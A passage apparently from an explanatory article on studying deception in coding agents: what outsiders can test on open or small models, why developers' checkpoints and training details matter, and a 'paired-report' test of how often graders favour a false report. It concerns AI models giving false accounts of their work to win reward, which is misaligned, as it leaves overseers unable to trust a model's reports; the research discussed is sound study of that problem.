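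Outsiders can also compare the released stages of an open model, and can vary graders and demonstrations on small models, as Feng and colleagues did with models of up to 32 billion parameters. But they can't be sure that the results hold for the strongest coding agents. To check, they would need a developer's intermediate checkpoints, which Højmark and colleagues had through their work with OpenAI, or at least details of how the developer trained its models. For example, Halstead and Westover predict more deception from models that received more of a certain kind of reinforcement learning, but only the developer knows how much each model received.

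The paired-report test would be the easiest for a developer to run on its real graders. It requires no new training, and the developer could publish how often the false report won without revealing the graders.
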